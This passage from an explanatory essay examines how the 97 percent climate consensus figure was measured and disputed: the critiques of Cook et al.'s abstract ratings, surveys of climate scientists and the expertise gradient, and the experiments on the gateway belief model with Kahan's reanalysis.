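Tol repeated the search by Cook's team without the word "global" in "global climate change" and found 53,359 papers instead of 13,458. Only 17 of the 50 most cited papers in the larger set were in the smaller one. He found reasons to expect bias in both directions and could not tell which way the sample was biased overall. Cook and colleagues replied that "climate change" often refers to a single region, and that Tol had no evidence that a different search would change the result. Lynas and colleagues later used the broader phrase for papers from 2012 onwards and found higher agreement.

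The raters are a more serious concern. They were volunteers, including the study's authors, recruited through a website that exists to rebut climate sceptics. They had also discussed some of the abstracts on a private forum, which Tol took as proof that their ratings were not independent. He knew about the discussions because someone had hacked the forum and its contents had appeared on a blog. Cook and colleagues said that the discussions were part of the training and that few of the raters' disagreements involved a possible rejection.

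Tol also checked whether the raters had changed their standards over time. In runs of 500 consecutive ratings, the average level fell outside the expected range about 24 percent of the time, when chance would produce 5 percent. Cook and colleagues objected to averaging the levels at all. One abstract at level 1 and one at level 5 have an average of 3, and so do two abstracts at level 3, but the first pair shows 50 percent agreement and the second 100 percent. When they calculated the percentage of agreement in each run of 500, it fell outside the expected range only 1.7 percent of the time. The two results are compatible, because raters could well have become more or less willing to call an abstract an implicit endorsement without any change in how often they saw rejections.

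Tol had asked for data showing which rater gave each rating and when, but Cook refused to release it. Cook and colleagues said they had not collected the times and had published everything else needed to repeat the study, except the raters' identities, because the university had promised the raters anonymity. They had also set up a web page where the public could rate the abstracts.

Replacing names with numbers would normally solve this privacy problem, but it might not have worked here. According to Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming* (2014), one co-author, the chemist Sarah Green, coded about half of the abstracts, so anyone could have recognised her from the totals. Her large share is also a reason to want the test, because her personal threshold for an implicit endorsement could noticeably affect the counts.

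The other check on the volunteers is to compare their ratings with those of authors who rated their own papers. Tol found that 63 percent of the paired ratings differed, and that 25 percent differed by more than one level. He called this a failed validation test. Cook and colleagues replied that the volunteers had seen only the abstracts, while the authors were rating whole papers. That explains much of the mismatch, since roughly half of it comes from papers whose abstracts stated no position but whose authors reported an endorsement in the full text. In 0.7 percent of the pairs, or about 15 papers, one rating was an endorsement and the other a rejection.

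The comparison suggests that the ratings are good enough to tell endorsement from rejection but poor at separating neighbouring levels. This is a bigger problem for critics who rely on the 64 abstracts at level 1 than for the headline figure, which combines levels 1 to 3. The volunteers also seem to have had little, if any, bias towards endorsement, since they found only about one percentage point more agreement than the authors did in the same papers.

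Tol returned to several of these complaints in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), two years after his first critique. He wrote that Cook's team had not tested for systematic differences between raters, had left many abstracts unaccounted for, and had not explained how they kept the raters independent. But he now said that clarifying these matters would establish the paper as "our best estimate of the consensus". In their reply the same year, Cook and 15 co-authors addressed such points in a technical supplement and maintained that none affected the percentage.

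### "Contribute", "most" and "dangerous"

The most practically important objection is that the combined figure measures agreement with a weak claim. Hobbs (2015), in a guest post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, explained why the size of the human share matters for policy. He started from a published estimate that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 2.0°C. That estimate assumes that greenhouse gases caused all of the recent warming, and if they caused only half, it falls to 1.0°C. Even a tripling of carbon dioxide by 2100 would then cause only about 1.5°C of warming, and the case for immediate, deep cuts in emissions would be much weaker. Someone who believed this would still agree that humans contribute to global warming.

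Hobbs also doubted that abstracts show what scientists think about the human share of warming. Between 1995 and 2007, the IPCC went from describing a "discernible" human influence to calling it very likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. Yet the proportion of abstracts at level 1, among those that took a position, hardly changed, rising from 1.2 percent in 1991–1995 to 1.7 percent in 2008–2011. Hobbs reread the five level 1 abstracts from the earliest years and thought that only one, by Richard Tol, attributed most of the warming to greenhouse gases.

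Cook and colleagues replied that when authors rated their own papers, agreement was between 96 and 98 percent under every definition used, including the strongest. Skeptical Science argued that these ratings are a better test because a full paper has room to quantify the human contribution. This is a fair answer, but it rests on only 237 papers. Hobbs is right that the 97 percent figure does not establish agreement that humans cause most of the warming. However, his example of a 50 percent human share is hypothetical and well below the IPCC's likely range.

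Few people who repeat the figure make any of these distinctions. Scientific American described how the popular media turned a finding about abstracts into "97 percent of scientists". The same article mistakenly gave the figure for abstracts as 97.2 percent, which is the result from authors' ratings of their own papers. Lynas and colleagues recalled a headline that 97 percent of "the world's science" supported the consensus. Tol, in criticising the study, described its finding as a claim about the whole scientific literature.

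Cook's team have been careless too. Their 2014 reply to Tol said that papers at levels 1 to 3 all endorse the claim that *most* of the recent warming is man-made, but this is true only of level 1. A reader who learned about the study from that reply would have the same misunderstanding that Hobbs complained about.

Restating the 97 percent figure as a share of scientists rather than papers can mislead, as Hobbs showed with an example. He combined the abstracts of Hansen and Richard Lindzen, a prominent sceptic, and found 19 endorsements and 3 rejections. Endorsements made up 86 percent of that total, even though the two scientists disagree.

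The best-known misstatement appeared on President Obama's Twitter account in 2013: "Ninety-seven percent of scientists agree: #climate change is real, man-made and dangerous." The tweet substituted scientists for papers and left out the majority of abstracts, which took no position on the cause of warming. It also added the claim that climate change is dangerous, which the study never tested because its rating scale did not cover danger. Many of the scientists may well hold that view, but the study did not measure how many.

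In *0.3% consensus, not 97.1%*, Monckton accused Cook's team of switching between three definitions of the consensus: that humans are causing warming, that they are causing most of it, and that the result will be catastrophic. He is right about the first two. He inferred the third from the team's remarks about public support for climate policy and from a sample sentence in their rating guide that mentioned a "catastrophic view" of the greenhouse effect. Cook and colleagues said that he and his co-authors had fabricated this definition, and nothing in the rating levels supports it.

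Politicians on both sides continued to use the dispute in ways that neither side's evidence justified. After Tol testified at a House hearing in 2014, Republican lawmakers said in a press release that the study had been "debunked", although Tol thought its conclusion was correct. According to Hobbs, Democrats at a 2015 Senate hearing repeated the phrase "97% consensus" without any sign that they knew who agreed about what.

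Tol's 2016 comment also compared the count with earlier studies, whose results he said ranged from 7 to 100 percent. Cook and his co-authors, including researchers who had conducted six other consensus studies, replied that the 7 percent came from a subgroup selected for being unconvinced. Among scientists who publish on climate, they found agreement of 90 to 100 percent, depending on the question, the date and the method. Powell reasonably objected that such a wide range hardly confirms 97 percent in particular. But the range does rule out both the 0.3 percent reported by Legates and colleagues and an even split among experts.

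Jon Krosnick, a social psychologist at Stanford University, told Scientific American that the study may measure the views expressed in the literature but doesn't establish what any defined group of scientists believes. Finding that out would require surveying scientists, and Krosnick had not yet seen anyone settle who should qualify for such a survey.

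## What surveys of climate scientists found

Surveys avoid the main difficulty with counting papers, which is guessing an author's view from an abstract about something else. Researchers can ask every scientist the same question and count each scientist once. A survey can also pick up doubts that a referee would have kept out of a journal. But the result depends on whom the researchers invite, how many respond, and how the question is worded.

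### The 77 specialists

In 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, published the best-known survey as a short report in Eos, a publication of the American Geophysical Union. They invited 10,257 Earth scientists, most of them from American universities, state geological surveys and federal laboratories. The online questionnaire took less than two minutes, and 3,146 people (30.7 percent) completed it.

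The first question was whether average global temperatures had risen, fallen or stayed much the same since before 1800, and 90 percent of respondents said they had risen. Eighty-two percent answered yes to the second question, which asked whether human activity was "a significant contributing factor" in the change in average global temperatures.

The 97 percent figure comes from a much smaller group. About 5 percent of the respondents gave climate science as their field, and 8.5 percent said that more than half of their recent peer-reviewed papers were about climate change. Only 79 people met both conditions. Of these, 76 said that temperatures had risen. On the second question, 75 of the 77 people counted, or 97.4 percent, said yes.

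Critics object that 77 people are too few to represent a field. If the 77 were a random sample of such specialists, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 91 to nearly 100 percent, which would be too wide to justify the precise figure but would rule out an evenly divided field. Non-response is a bigger worry, because nobody knows how many specialists ignored the invitation or what they thought.

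The objection to the wording is stronger. "Significant" could mean a quarter of the warming or all of it, so the answers don't show how many of the 75 would have said "most".

Doran later moved to Louisiana State University (LSU) and repeated the survey with a new team. According to LSU's *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved*, they invited 10,929 Earth scientists in September 2019, and 2,780 replied, or about 25 percent. This time the team independently confirmed who was a climate expert, and asked whether the Earth is getting warmer "mostly because of human activity". *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) reported that 151 of the 153 confirmed experts agreed, or 98.7 percent. Agreement was 100 percent among those who had published at least 20 climate papers in the previous five years, and 91 percent among all respondents.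 The new survey largely answers the objections about the size of the group and the word "significant", but not the one about non-response, because an even smaller share of the invited scientists replied.

### Asking about "most" of the warming

Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch, who worked at a German coastal research institute, surveyed climate scientists five times between 1996 and early 2016. In 1996, 41 percent agreed that climate change was mostly the result of human causes and 45 percent disagreed. By 2003, 56 percent agreed and 30 percent disagreed. In 2008, 83.5 percent were convinced to at least a large extent, but Bray and von Storch had changed the question to ask about "recent or near future" climate change, so respondents could agree based on what they expected to happen.

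These surveys had other problems. Bray and von Storch ran the 2003 survey online with a shared password, and critics said the password had reached a mailing list of climate sceptics. The researchers replied that their statistical checks had found no significant irregularities. In 2008, only 18 percent of the invited scientists responded, and 36 percent of respondents took "climate change" to mean any change in climate, at any time and for any reason. Someone thinking of ice ages might well deny that humans cause most climate change while accepting that they caused the recent warming.

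The question stayed the same from 2008 onwards, and the share of respondents choosing the top of the seven-point scale ("very much" convinced) rose from 35 percent that year to 43 percent in 2013 and 48 percent in 2015–16. In 2013 Bray and von Storch also asked what percentage of recent warming was human-caused. Seventy-three percent of respondents put it between 70 and 100 percent, and 1.5 percent said zero. This question is more useful than a scale of conviction because it separates how much of the warming respondents attribute to humans from how sure they are.

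Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues surveyed a broader group for PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency (*Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming*, 2014). The 1,868 respondents included people who study the impacts of climate change and ways of limiting it (PBL, *Climate Science Survey. Questions and Responses*). The team contacted about 6,550 people and deliberately included some 200 who had signed statements critical of mainstream climate science (PBL background report, 2015). The critics made up almost 5 percent of respondents, and about half of them had published on climate only outside peer-reviewed journals.

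The team also had people with a wide range of opinions review the questions in advance. Skeptical Science's *Survey confirms scientific consensus on human-caused global warming* reports that some respondents still thought "warmists" had written them, while more suspected the opposite.

Of the 1,868 respondents, 1,461 took a position, and 84 percent of those said that greenhouse gases had caused more than half of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. Among those with more than ten climate papers, the figure was 89 percent. If the 407 respondents who took no position count as not agreeing, overall agreement falls to about 66 percent.

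Leaving these people out is harder to justify than leaving out papers that never mention the cause of warming, because researchers asked them directly, and a scientist who gives no answer may be unsure. But many of the respondents worked on impacts or policy, and an economist's uncertainty about how much of the warming greenhouse gases caused is not evidence that physicists disagree.

Verheggen and colleagues also thought the wording of the IPCC's 2007 report may have led respondents to underestimate the role of greenhouse gases, because it gave only a lower limit for their contribution. They found that the respondents who considered human influence insignificant reported the most frequent media coverage of their views. If that is typical, people who follow the news hear from dissenters disproportionately often, which could help explain the consensus gap.

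### Classifying scientists by their signatures

Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010), in *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, used public documents that carried researchers' names, rather than a survey, to sort 1,372 of them into two groups. The "convinced" group was made up of people who had signed any of four statements supporting action on climate change, plus all 619 contributors to the physical-science volume of the IPCC's 2007 report. The "unconvinced" group had signed sceptical statements. The team then ranked everyone by number of climate publications. Among the top 200, between 97 and 98 percent were convinced, and only one of the top 50 was unconvinced.

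Across all 1,372 researchers, 66 percent were convinced. That figure means very little because it depends on how many names were on each list, and adding one long sceptical petition would have lowered it. The comparison becomes informative when the researchers are ranked by publications.

The most obvious objection is that Anderegg and colleagues counted about 500 people as convinced because they had helped to write an IPCC report. Only 117 of the 619 contributors had signed one of the supportive statements. The team acknowledged that they were assuming the rest agreed, but argued that anyone who rejected the report's main conclusions would probably have withdrawn, and noted that only one of the 619 had signed a sceptical statement. They also repeated the analysis using signatures alone and got similar results.

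Signatures have their own weakness, however, because the four statements also recommended policies. According to *Links to source documents*, a web page by the co-author Jim Prall, one of them was the 2007 Bali Climate Declaration, which had 212 signatories. A scientist who accepted human-caused warming but disliked the declaration's policy demands had good reason not to sign it.

Other critics objected to dividing researchers into two camps. In *A Closer Look at Climate Change Skepticism*, the climate scientist Roger Pielke Sr. rejected the idea that the IPCC's opponents all deny warming or any human role in it. Anderegg and colleagues replied that only three of the 1,372 researchers were in both groups, two of them because they had unwittingly signed a statement they did not support. This small overlap doesn't show that few scientists hold intermediate views, because a scientist with such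 views would probably have signed neither kind of statement and so would not be in the study.

The team acknowledged that they could not speak for scientists who had signed nothing, some of whom have employers that forbid signing. They cited Doran and Zimmerman in support, describing the survey as covering 3,146 people and finding 97 percent agreement among active climate researchers. They did not mention that the 97 percent figure was based on 77 of those people.

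Open petitions have all of these problems and lack the check on publications. The best-known example is the Oregon Petition, which disputes that greenhouse gases will cause catastrophic warming and has collected tens of thousands of signatures from Americans with science degrees. Nobody records how many people read a petition and declined to sign, so the rate of agreement among those who read it is unknown. If 30,000 of ten million eligible people signed, the resulting 0.3 percent would not be an estimate of agreement either, since most of the others may never have heard of the petition. The number of signatures also doesn't show how many signatories study the climate.

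The list of signatories to a public declaration can be unreliable. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes the Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which claimed to refute the scientific consensus on climate change. Many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed it.

### The expertise gradient

In most of these surveys, agreement rises as the sample narrows to scientists who publish more on the climate, a pattern called the expertise gradient. Cook and his co-authors show it in a table of results from earlier studies in their 2016 reply to Tol. Besides the surveys already described, the table includes a 1991 Gallup poll of American meteorologists and geophysicists, a survey of the American Meteorological Society (AMS) by Stenhouse and colleagues, a Pew Research Center survey of members of a general American scientific association, and a survey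 by Carlton and colleagues of scientists at big universities, mostly in the Midwest.

The table below lists the surveys that reported results for both a broad sample and a specialist group, plus the 2019 survey. Sample sizes are in brackets.

| Survey | Claim | Whole sample | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 1991 | Human-induced greenhouse warming is occurring | 66% (400) | 67% (97) |
| Doran and Zimmerman | Humans are a significant factor | 82% (3,146) | 97% (77) |
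| Verheggen and colleagues | Greenhouse gases caused over half | 84% (1,461) | 89% (623) |
| Stenhouse and colleagues | Humans contributed | 73% (1,821) | 93% (124) |
| Carlton and colleagues | Humans are a significant factor | 92% (698) | 97% (306) |
| Pew | Mostly human activity | 87% (3,748) | 93% (132) |
| Myers and colleagues | Mostly human activity | 91% (2,780) | 98.7% (153) |

The University of Bristol's press release for the reply, *Consensus on consensus confirms 97 per cent of experts are convinced* (2016), replaced the reply's range of 90 to 100 percent with a single figure of 97 percent.

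The range depends on which claim one chooses. Of the AMS specialists surveyed by Stenhouse and colleagues, 78 percent said that the warming of the past 150 years was mostly human-caused, and another 10 percent thought human and natural causes were equally important. A further 6 percent said that not enough was known to decide, but nearly all of them accepted in an emailed follow-up that humans had made some contribution. Adding these groups gives the 93 percent in the table. Agreement that the warming was mostly human-caused, the stronger claim, was well below the bottom of the published range.

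There are two main explanations for why agreement is higher among specialists. People who know the evidence best may be the most likely to find it convincing, or people who already worry about global warming may be more likely to become climate scientists, while doubters choose other subjects or leave the field. A single survey can't distinguish between the two, because both predict the same pattern. The same question comes up about researchers who specialise in AI risk.

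Comparing surveys over time gives limited evidence about why specialists are more convinced than others. In 1991, 67 percent of specialists were convinced, compared with 66 percent of everyone else. If the field had always attracted believers, the gap should already have been larger. Specialists became much more convinced over the next two decades, as the warming continued and the evidence about its cause improved. This pattern fits better with evidence persuading specialists than with believers choosing the field. However, the 1991 group was small, and the subject also became more political in those years, which could have led more believers to choose it.

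Agreement also rose among meteorologists outside the field, from 64 percent in the first survey, by Doran and Zimmerman, to 91 percent in the repeat ten years later. Selection into climate science can't explain this rise, because these meteorologists never joined the field. However, some may have deferred to the specialists, and the earlier figure comes from only 36 meteorologists.

Selection or professional loyalty probably does affect the lower end of the gradient. Doran and Zimmerman found that only 47 percent of the economic geologists in their survey thought human activity was a significant factor, and estimated from a Gallup poll that 58 percent of the public would have said yes. Economic geologists study deposits of minerals and fuels and know far more about the Earth than the average citizen, so ignorance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. By 2019, agreement among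 respondents who listed economic geology as one of their fields was 84 percent, still the lowest of any specialty.

Critics of Anderegg and colleagues offered a third explanation, that journals suppress sceptical research, leaving sceptics with fewer publications. The team replied with evidence that doesn't depend on journals. In a sample of the unconvinced researchers, 30 percent had no documented PhD or had one outside the natural sciences, compared with an estimated 5 percent of mainstream climate researchers. This is a good reply to the charge of suppression but not to the charge of selection, because choosing a PhD subject is one way people select themselves into a field.

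*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* later found a similar difference in publications. Only 224 of 386 prominent contrarians had any papers in its database of climate research. Those 224 had 3,367 papers in total, while the 224 most-cited scientists in its group of climate scientists had 12,665. Selecting the most-cited scientists exaggerates the difference.

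None of these surveys followed individual scientists through their careers, which would be the best way to test whether doubters change their minds as they learn more. But selection into the field can now have only a limited effect on the level of agreement, because even among Earth scientists in general, about 90 percent agree that humans cause most of the warming.

### From cause to danger, forecasts and policy

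A 2007 survey shows most clearly how agreement changes with the question, because the same people answered every part. Farnsworth and Lichter analysed replies from 489 American scientists, about half of those contacted. Of these, 97 percent said that temperatures had risen over the past century, and 84 percent said that human-induced warming was occurring. But only 41 percent expected severe or catastrophic effects over the next 50 to 100 years, while 44 percent expected moderate effects and 13 percent trivial or mild ones.

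Bray and von Storch found a different pattern in 2015–16, when almost as many respondents were strongly convinced that climate change was dangerous as that it was mostly human-caused. Seventy-nine percent were "very much" convinced that climate change was happening, 48 percent that it was mostly human-caused, and 46 percent that it posed "a very serious and dangerous threat to humanity".

The 88 percent figure for "crisis" comes from a poll by the journal *Nature*, reprinted as Scientific American's *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* (2021). *Nature* contacted the 233 living scientists who wrote the IPCC's 2021 physical-science report, and 92 replied. About 81 of them therefore called global warming a crisis. The true share among all 233 could be anywhere from 35 to 95 percent, depending on the views of those who did not reply. Two scientists objected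 in a letter to *Nature* that the poll was about opinions, not science. The poll appeared in a news feature and not a research paper, according to Scimex's *Nearly two-thirds of surveyed climate experts foresee at least 3°C warming*, but *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* still used it in its "updated" consensus message.

IPCC authors disagree more about how warm the planet will get. Six in ten of those who answered *Nature*'s survey expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100, and more than a fifth expected countries to limit it to 2°C. The Guardian later approached 843 lead authors and review editors, and 380 replied. According to The Irish Times' *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024), almost 80 percent of respondents expected at least 2.5°C, almost half expected at least 3°C, and about a quarter expected 2°C or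 less.

Wynes, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, surveyed 211 IPCC authors, with a response rate of 23 percent, and asked for probabilities as well as forecasts of warming. Eighty-six percent of respondents expected warming to exceed 2°C, and the median forecast was 2.7°C. The median probability of warming reaching 3°C was 50 percent overall, 60 percent among experts on impacts and 40 percent among experts on cutting emissions.

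These forecasts combine climate physics with guesses about politics. Independent estimates also put warming at about 2.7°C under current policies, so the typical respondent seems to have expected little further action. Training in atmospheric physics doesn't give scientists special insight into what governments will do over the next 75 years. In the Guardian's survey, 52 percent of respondents under 50 expected at least 3°C, compared with 38 percent of those over 50. Women were also more pessimistic than men. Such gaps would be surprising on a question that physical evidence could settle.

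The forecasts were not entirely consistent either. In the survey by Wynes and colleagues, the median respondent expected the world to reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2075. In the IPCC's scenarios, that date corresponds to about 2°C of warming, which is less than the survey's median forecast of 2.7°C. Respondents may have distrusted the scenarios, misunderstood them or read the questions differently.

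Wynes and colleagues also asked respondents to predict their peers' answers. On all four questions, respondents' own forecasts correlated with the forecasts they expected from their peers, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.78. Scientists with extreme expectations tended to think they were closer to the average than they were. One scientist's account of what "most of us" believe is therefore a poor substitute for a survey, especially when opinions vary widely.

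Scientists can largely agree on policy if the claim is general enough. UC San Diego reported a survey of scientists in which 91 percent of respondents said that limiting the effects of climate change requires fundamental social, political and economic changes. Agreeing with that does not imply support for a specific policy, such as a carbon tax or nuclear power. Scientists can also support action without being sure of the cause. In Bray and von Storch's 2003 survey, 80 percent of respondents rejected the idea that uncertainty removed the need for immediate policy decisions, although only 56 percent agreed that climate change was mostly human-caused.

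Two-thirds of the IPCC authors who answered *Nature*'s survey said they took part in climate advocacy, but nearly three-quarters thought that the IPCC itself should stay out of it.

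## The gateway belief model and whether its causal chain holds

According to the gateway belief model (GBM), a consensus message works in steps. It first raises perceived consensus, meaning that people think more scientists agree. They then become more convinced that the planet is warming and that humans are the cause, and they worry more. Those beliefs and worries increase their support for action.

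The model grew out of survey research. Ding (2011) found that people who perceived more scientific agreement also gave more support to climate action, and that their other beliefs about the climate explained the connection. But a survey of this kind can't show whether the perception or the support came first. Someone who already wants deep cuts in emissions may assume that the experts agree with them.

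In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues report an experiment that tested whether perceived consensus causes the other changes. They predicted that the message would affect support only through the chain.

### Multiplying the links

Psychologists call such a chain mediation, because one thing affects another through something in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message raises perceived consensus by 10 points on a 100-point scale, that each extra point of perceived consensus raises belief in human causation by 0.2 points, and that each extra point of belief raises support for action by 0.3 points. The message's indirect effect on support is the product of these three numbers, 10 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.6 points. Its direct effect is whatever it does to support by other routes, and its total effect is the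 sum of the two.

Researchers can sometimes detect an indirect effect without detecting a direct or total effect. One possible reason is that the direct effect has the opposite sign. For example, if a message raises average support by 0.6 points through the causal chain but also irritates some people, which lowers average support by 0.6 points, the total effect is zero even though the chain works as described.

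More often the problem is noise. Answers about support vary a lot from person to person, so a comparison of the two groups might have a margin of error of 3 points, which would hide an effect of 0.6. The separate links are easier to detect because the first is large and researchers can estimate the others from everyone in the study, including the control group. They check whether the people whose perceived consensus rose most also became more convinced, and whether those who did also became more supportive.

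This extra precision has a drawback, because researchers randomize who sees the message but not whose beliefs change or by how much. Some people might give slightly higher answers to every question the second time because the first round got them thinking about the climate. Their perceived consensus, belief and support would then rise together, and the product of the links would be positive even if the message had no effect on support.

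### The experiments of 2015 and 2019

The first experiment had 1,104 participants from an American online panel. They answered questions about the climate, and most then saw one of ten versions of the 97 percent message, including plain text, pie charts and metaphors. The control group read news about other subjects, such as a new Star Wars series. Everyone then answered the same questions again.

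The message raised perceived consensus by 12.8 points compared with the control group. Across the whole sample, each one-point rise in perceived consensus was associated with increases of 0.12 points in the belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points in the belief that humans cause it, and 0.07 points in worry. A one-point rise in worry was associated with 0.19 points more support for action, and a one-point rise in either belief with 0.08 points more.

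Multiplying the coefficients along each route from the message to support and adding the results gives an indirect effect of about half a point on a 100-point scale. Nearly half of that effect runs through worry. The team later reported an indirect effect of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.12, which is tiny but statistically significant.

For the replication in *The gateway belief model*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019) recruited 6,301 Americans and divided them almost equally between the message and control groups. To try to disguise the study's purpose, they mixed the first round of climate questions with others about drunk driving and the Apple Watch. They then told participants that they would see a statement picked at random from a large database, but it was always "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused global warming is happening". The control group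 sorted words instead. Everyone then answered some questions about a Star Wars film before answering the climate questions again.

| Outcome (scale) | Average change, message group | Average change, control group | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus (0–100) | +16.81 | +0.62 | 0.88 |
| Warming is happening (1–7) | +0.21 | +0.08 | 0.14 |
| Humans cause it (1–7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | 0.23 |
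| Worry (1–7) | +0.28 | +0.18 | 0.11 |
| Support for action (1–7) | +0.11 | +0.03 | 0.09 |

All five differences were statistically significant, and they were smaller for measures further removed from what the message said, as the model predicts. But worry also rose in the control group, who had only sorted words, by nearly two thirds as much as in the group that received the message.

One prediction failed in 2019, when beliefs and worry accounted for only about 40 percent of the link between perceived consensus and support, and the rest was a direct connection. In 2015 they had accounted for all of it. Van der Linden and colleagues thought the change was probably because the new experiment had stronger effects overall, and said it strengthened the case for a connection between perceived consensus and support. It could equally mean that something outside the model influenced people's answers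 on both.

### Kahan's reanalysis

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how cultural values shape views of risk, reanalysed the 2015 data. In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), he argued that the message had changed people's estimates of the consensus and little else. The original paper had reported how beliefs, worry and support changed for the whole sample, without separating people who saw the message from people who didn't.

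When he separated them, support had risen 2.1 points more in the message group, on a scale of 0 to 100, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 2.5-point difference in belief that climate change is happening was not significant either. After the experiment, 27 percent of the message group chose the highest possible level of support, compared with 29 percent of the control group. He found significant effects on worry and on belief that humans are causing climate change, but the message explained less than 1 percent of the variation in either.

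*Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, the reply by van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, objected that mediation doesn't require a detectable total effect. That is correct, and the 2015 data are a good example. Kahan's result implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.5 to 4.7 points for the total effect on support, which is too imprecise to reveal an indirect effect of half a point. Much of the imprecision comes from the small control group, which had only 115 people, compared with 989 who saw a message.

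The two sides hardly disagree about the averages. Van der Linden and colleagues reported p-values of 0.05 for support and 0.08 for the belief that climate change is happening, using a test for change in only one direction. Kahan's values, 0.11 and 0.17, come from a test for change in either direction, which roughly doubles them. The reply's best new evidence is the share of people who shifted by more than the median amount. For support, this was 40 percent of the message group and 21 percent of the control group. That suggests the message nudged many people slightly, although this comparison is one of several tests the team reported after the dispute began.

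The replication establishes that the message affected support, at least in that sample. Kahan had calculated that the 2015 data were nine times more consistent with no effect on support than with an effect. In 2019 a similar calculation favoured an effect by 13 to 1. The team had already posted the replication's results online in 2016, and Kahan objected in his paper that a massive sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant. But a large sample is the right way to test for a small effect. The effect was 0.08 points on a seven-point scale, and the meta-analyses and the 27-country test are better evidence than any single experiment on whether a difference that small matters.

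Two of Kahan's other objections hold up better. One is that the question on human causation first told people to assume that climate change is happening, so someone who thinks the planet isn't warming could raise their answer without believing that humans are warming it. Van der Linden and colleagues kept that wording in 2019, so the objection also applies to the largest effect they found on personal belief.

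His other strong objection is that the published model has only one arrow from the message, to perceived consensus. Every later link describes how answers moved together across the sample, whether or not people had seen the message. The team replied that an earlier version had arrows from the message to everything, but it dropped the extra ones because they added nothing once the model included perceived consensus. It also denied that the links were merely correlational, saying that the model used the changes in each person's answers.

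Leaving redundant arrows out of the model is reasonable, and analyzing changes in each person's answers removes stable differences between people, such as education or party, but not whatever shifts several answers at once during the survey. Kahan suggested that beliefs, worry and support may all express a single feeling about climate change. Van der Linden and colleagues found this unconvincing because much research distinguishes analysis of a risk from feelings about it. But that research doesn't show that five single questions, answered within minutes of each other, measure five separate things.

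### What random assignment supports

The table separates the steps that random assignment tested from those that depend on correlated changes.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Message raises perceived consensus | Random assignment, with a large effect in both experiments |
| Message raises belief in human causation, and worry | Random assignment, with small effects in both experiments |
| Message raises the belief that warming is happening | Random assignment, clear only in 2019 |
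| Message raises support for action | Random assignment, clear only in 2019 |
| Perceived consensus raises beliefs and worry | Correlated changes, plus the assumption that the message has no other route |
| Beliefs and worry raise support | Correlated changes |

The assumption about other routes is plausible but unproven. The message that experts have concluded that humans are changing the climate might persuade someone of that conclusion without their giving much thought to the percentage. It might also improve their opinion of climate scientists.

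The evidence is weakest for the last step, from beliefs and worry to support for action. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that they could not establish this step without separate experiments that manipulate beliefs and worry. Researchers could, for example, randomly assign some people to read something that increases their worry without mentioning scientists, and then see whether their support increases too. An experiment that Kahan cites gives some reason for doubt, because its message immediately raised belief in human causation but did not raise support for climate policies.

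Others have tested parts of the model, with mixed results. According to Kerr and van der Linden, researchers have applied it to genetically modified food, vaccines, vitamin supplements and Brexit. Landrum and Slater list four studies that tried to extend the work but did not replicate its findings.

### Following people over time, and asking them first

Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, ran an experiment with psychology students. Messages about climate change and genetically modified food increased the students' agreement with scientists, and changes in perceived consensus statistically accounted for the increase. However, Kerr and Wilson thought that a single message might have only a limited effect.

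In a separate study the same year, the two researchers surveyed 356 students in New Zealand twice, five months apart. Using a cross-lagged analysis, which allows for what each person already believed, they found that perceived consensus in the first survey didn't predict belief in the second.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2018) replied in *Perceptions of scientific consensus predict later beliefs* that there was little change to predict, since the students' average estimate of the consensus went from 78.0 to 78.7 percent and their average belief barely moved. They repeated the analysis with a national American panel from March and September 2015, and this time perceived consensus did predict later belief, with a standardised coefficient of 0.24. This means that people who were one standard deviation higher on perceived consensus in March were about a quarter of a standard deviation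 higher on belief in September, after allowing for their earlier belief.

The American panel is better evidence than a sample of students who already mostly agreed. But in the panel, belief also predicted later perceived consensus, with a coefficient of 0.16, and the difference between the coefficients for the two directions was not quite significant. The model doesn't include an effect of belief on perceived consensus, but one is plausible, since people who accept human-caused warming may conclude that scientists must accept it too.

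A third factor could also have influenced both answers. The data came from a project on how Pope Francis had changed the conversation about global warming, and people who followed that news might have revised both. Van der Linden and colleagues themselves considered experiments much stronger evidence than panels of this kind.

Both the 2015 study and the replication are limited because they asked people for their views before showing them the message. An experiment published in 2021 tested whether this matters. The message changed beliefs only among people who had first given their views, and it did not change worry or support in either group.

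There are at least two ways to interpret that result. Someone who guesses 60 percent and then reads 97 percent may be struck by how far off they were, or may sense that the researchers want them to change their answer. People aren't normally asked for an estimate before they see a headline, so the usual design could exaggerate a campaign's effect. But asking first also makes an experiment more sensitive, because researchers can compare each person's answers before and after. A study that skips the first round of questions and finds no effect is therefore weaker evidence that there is none.

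### Two accounts of the listener

People might reason about a consensus message in either of two ways. These have different implications for conservatives, who in the United States are more likely to doubt human-caused warming.

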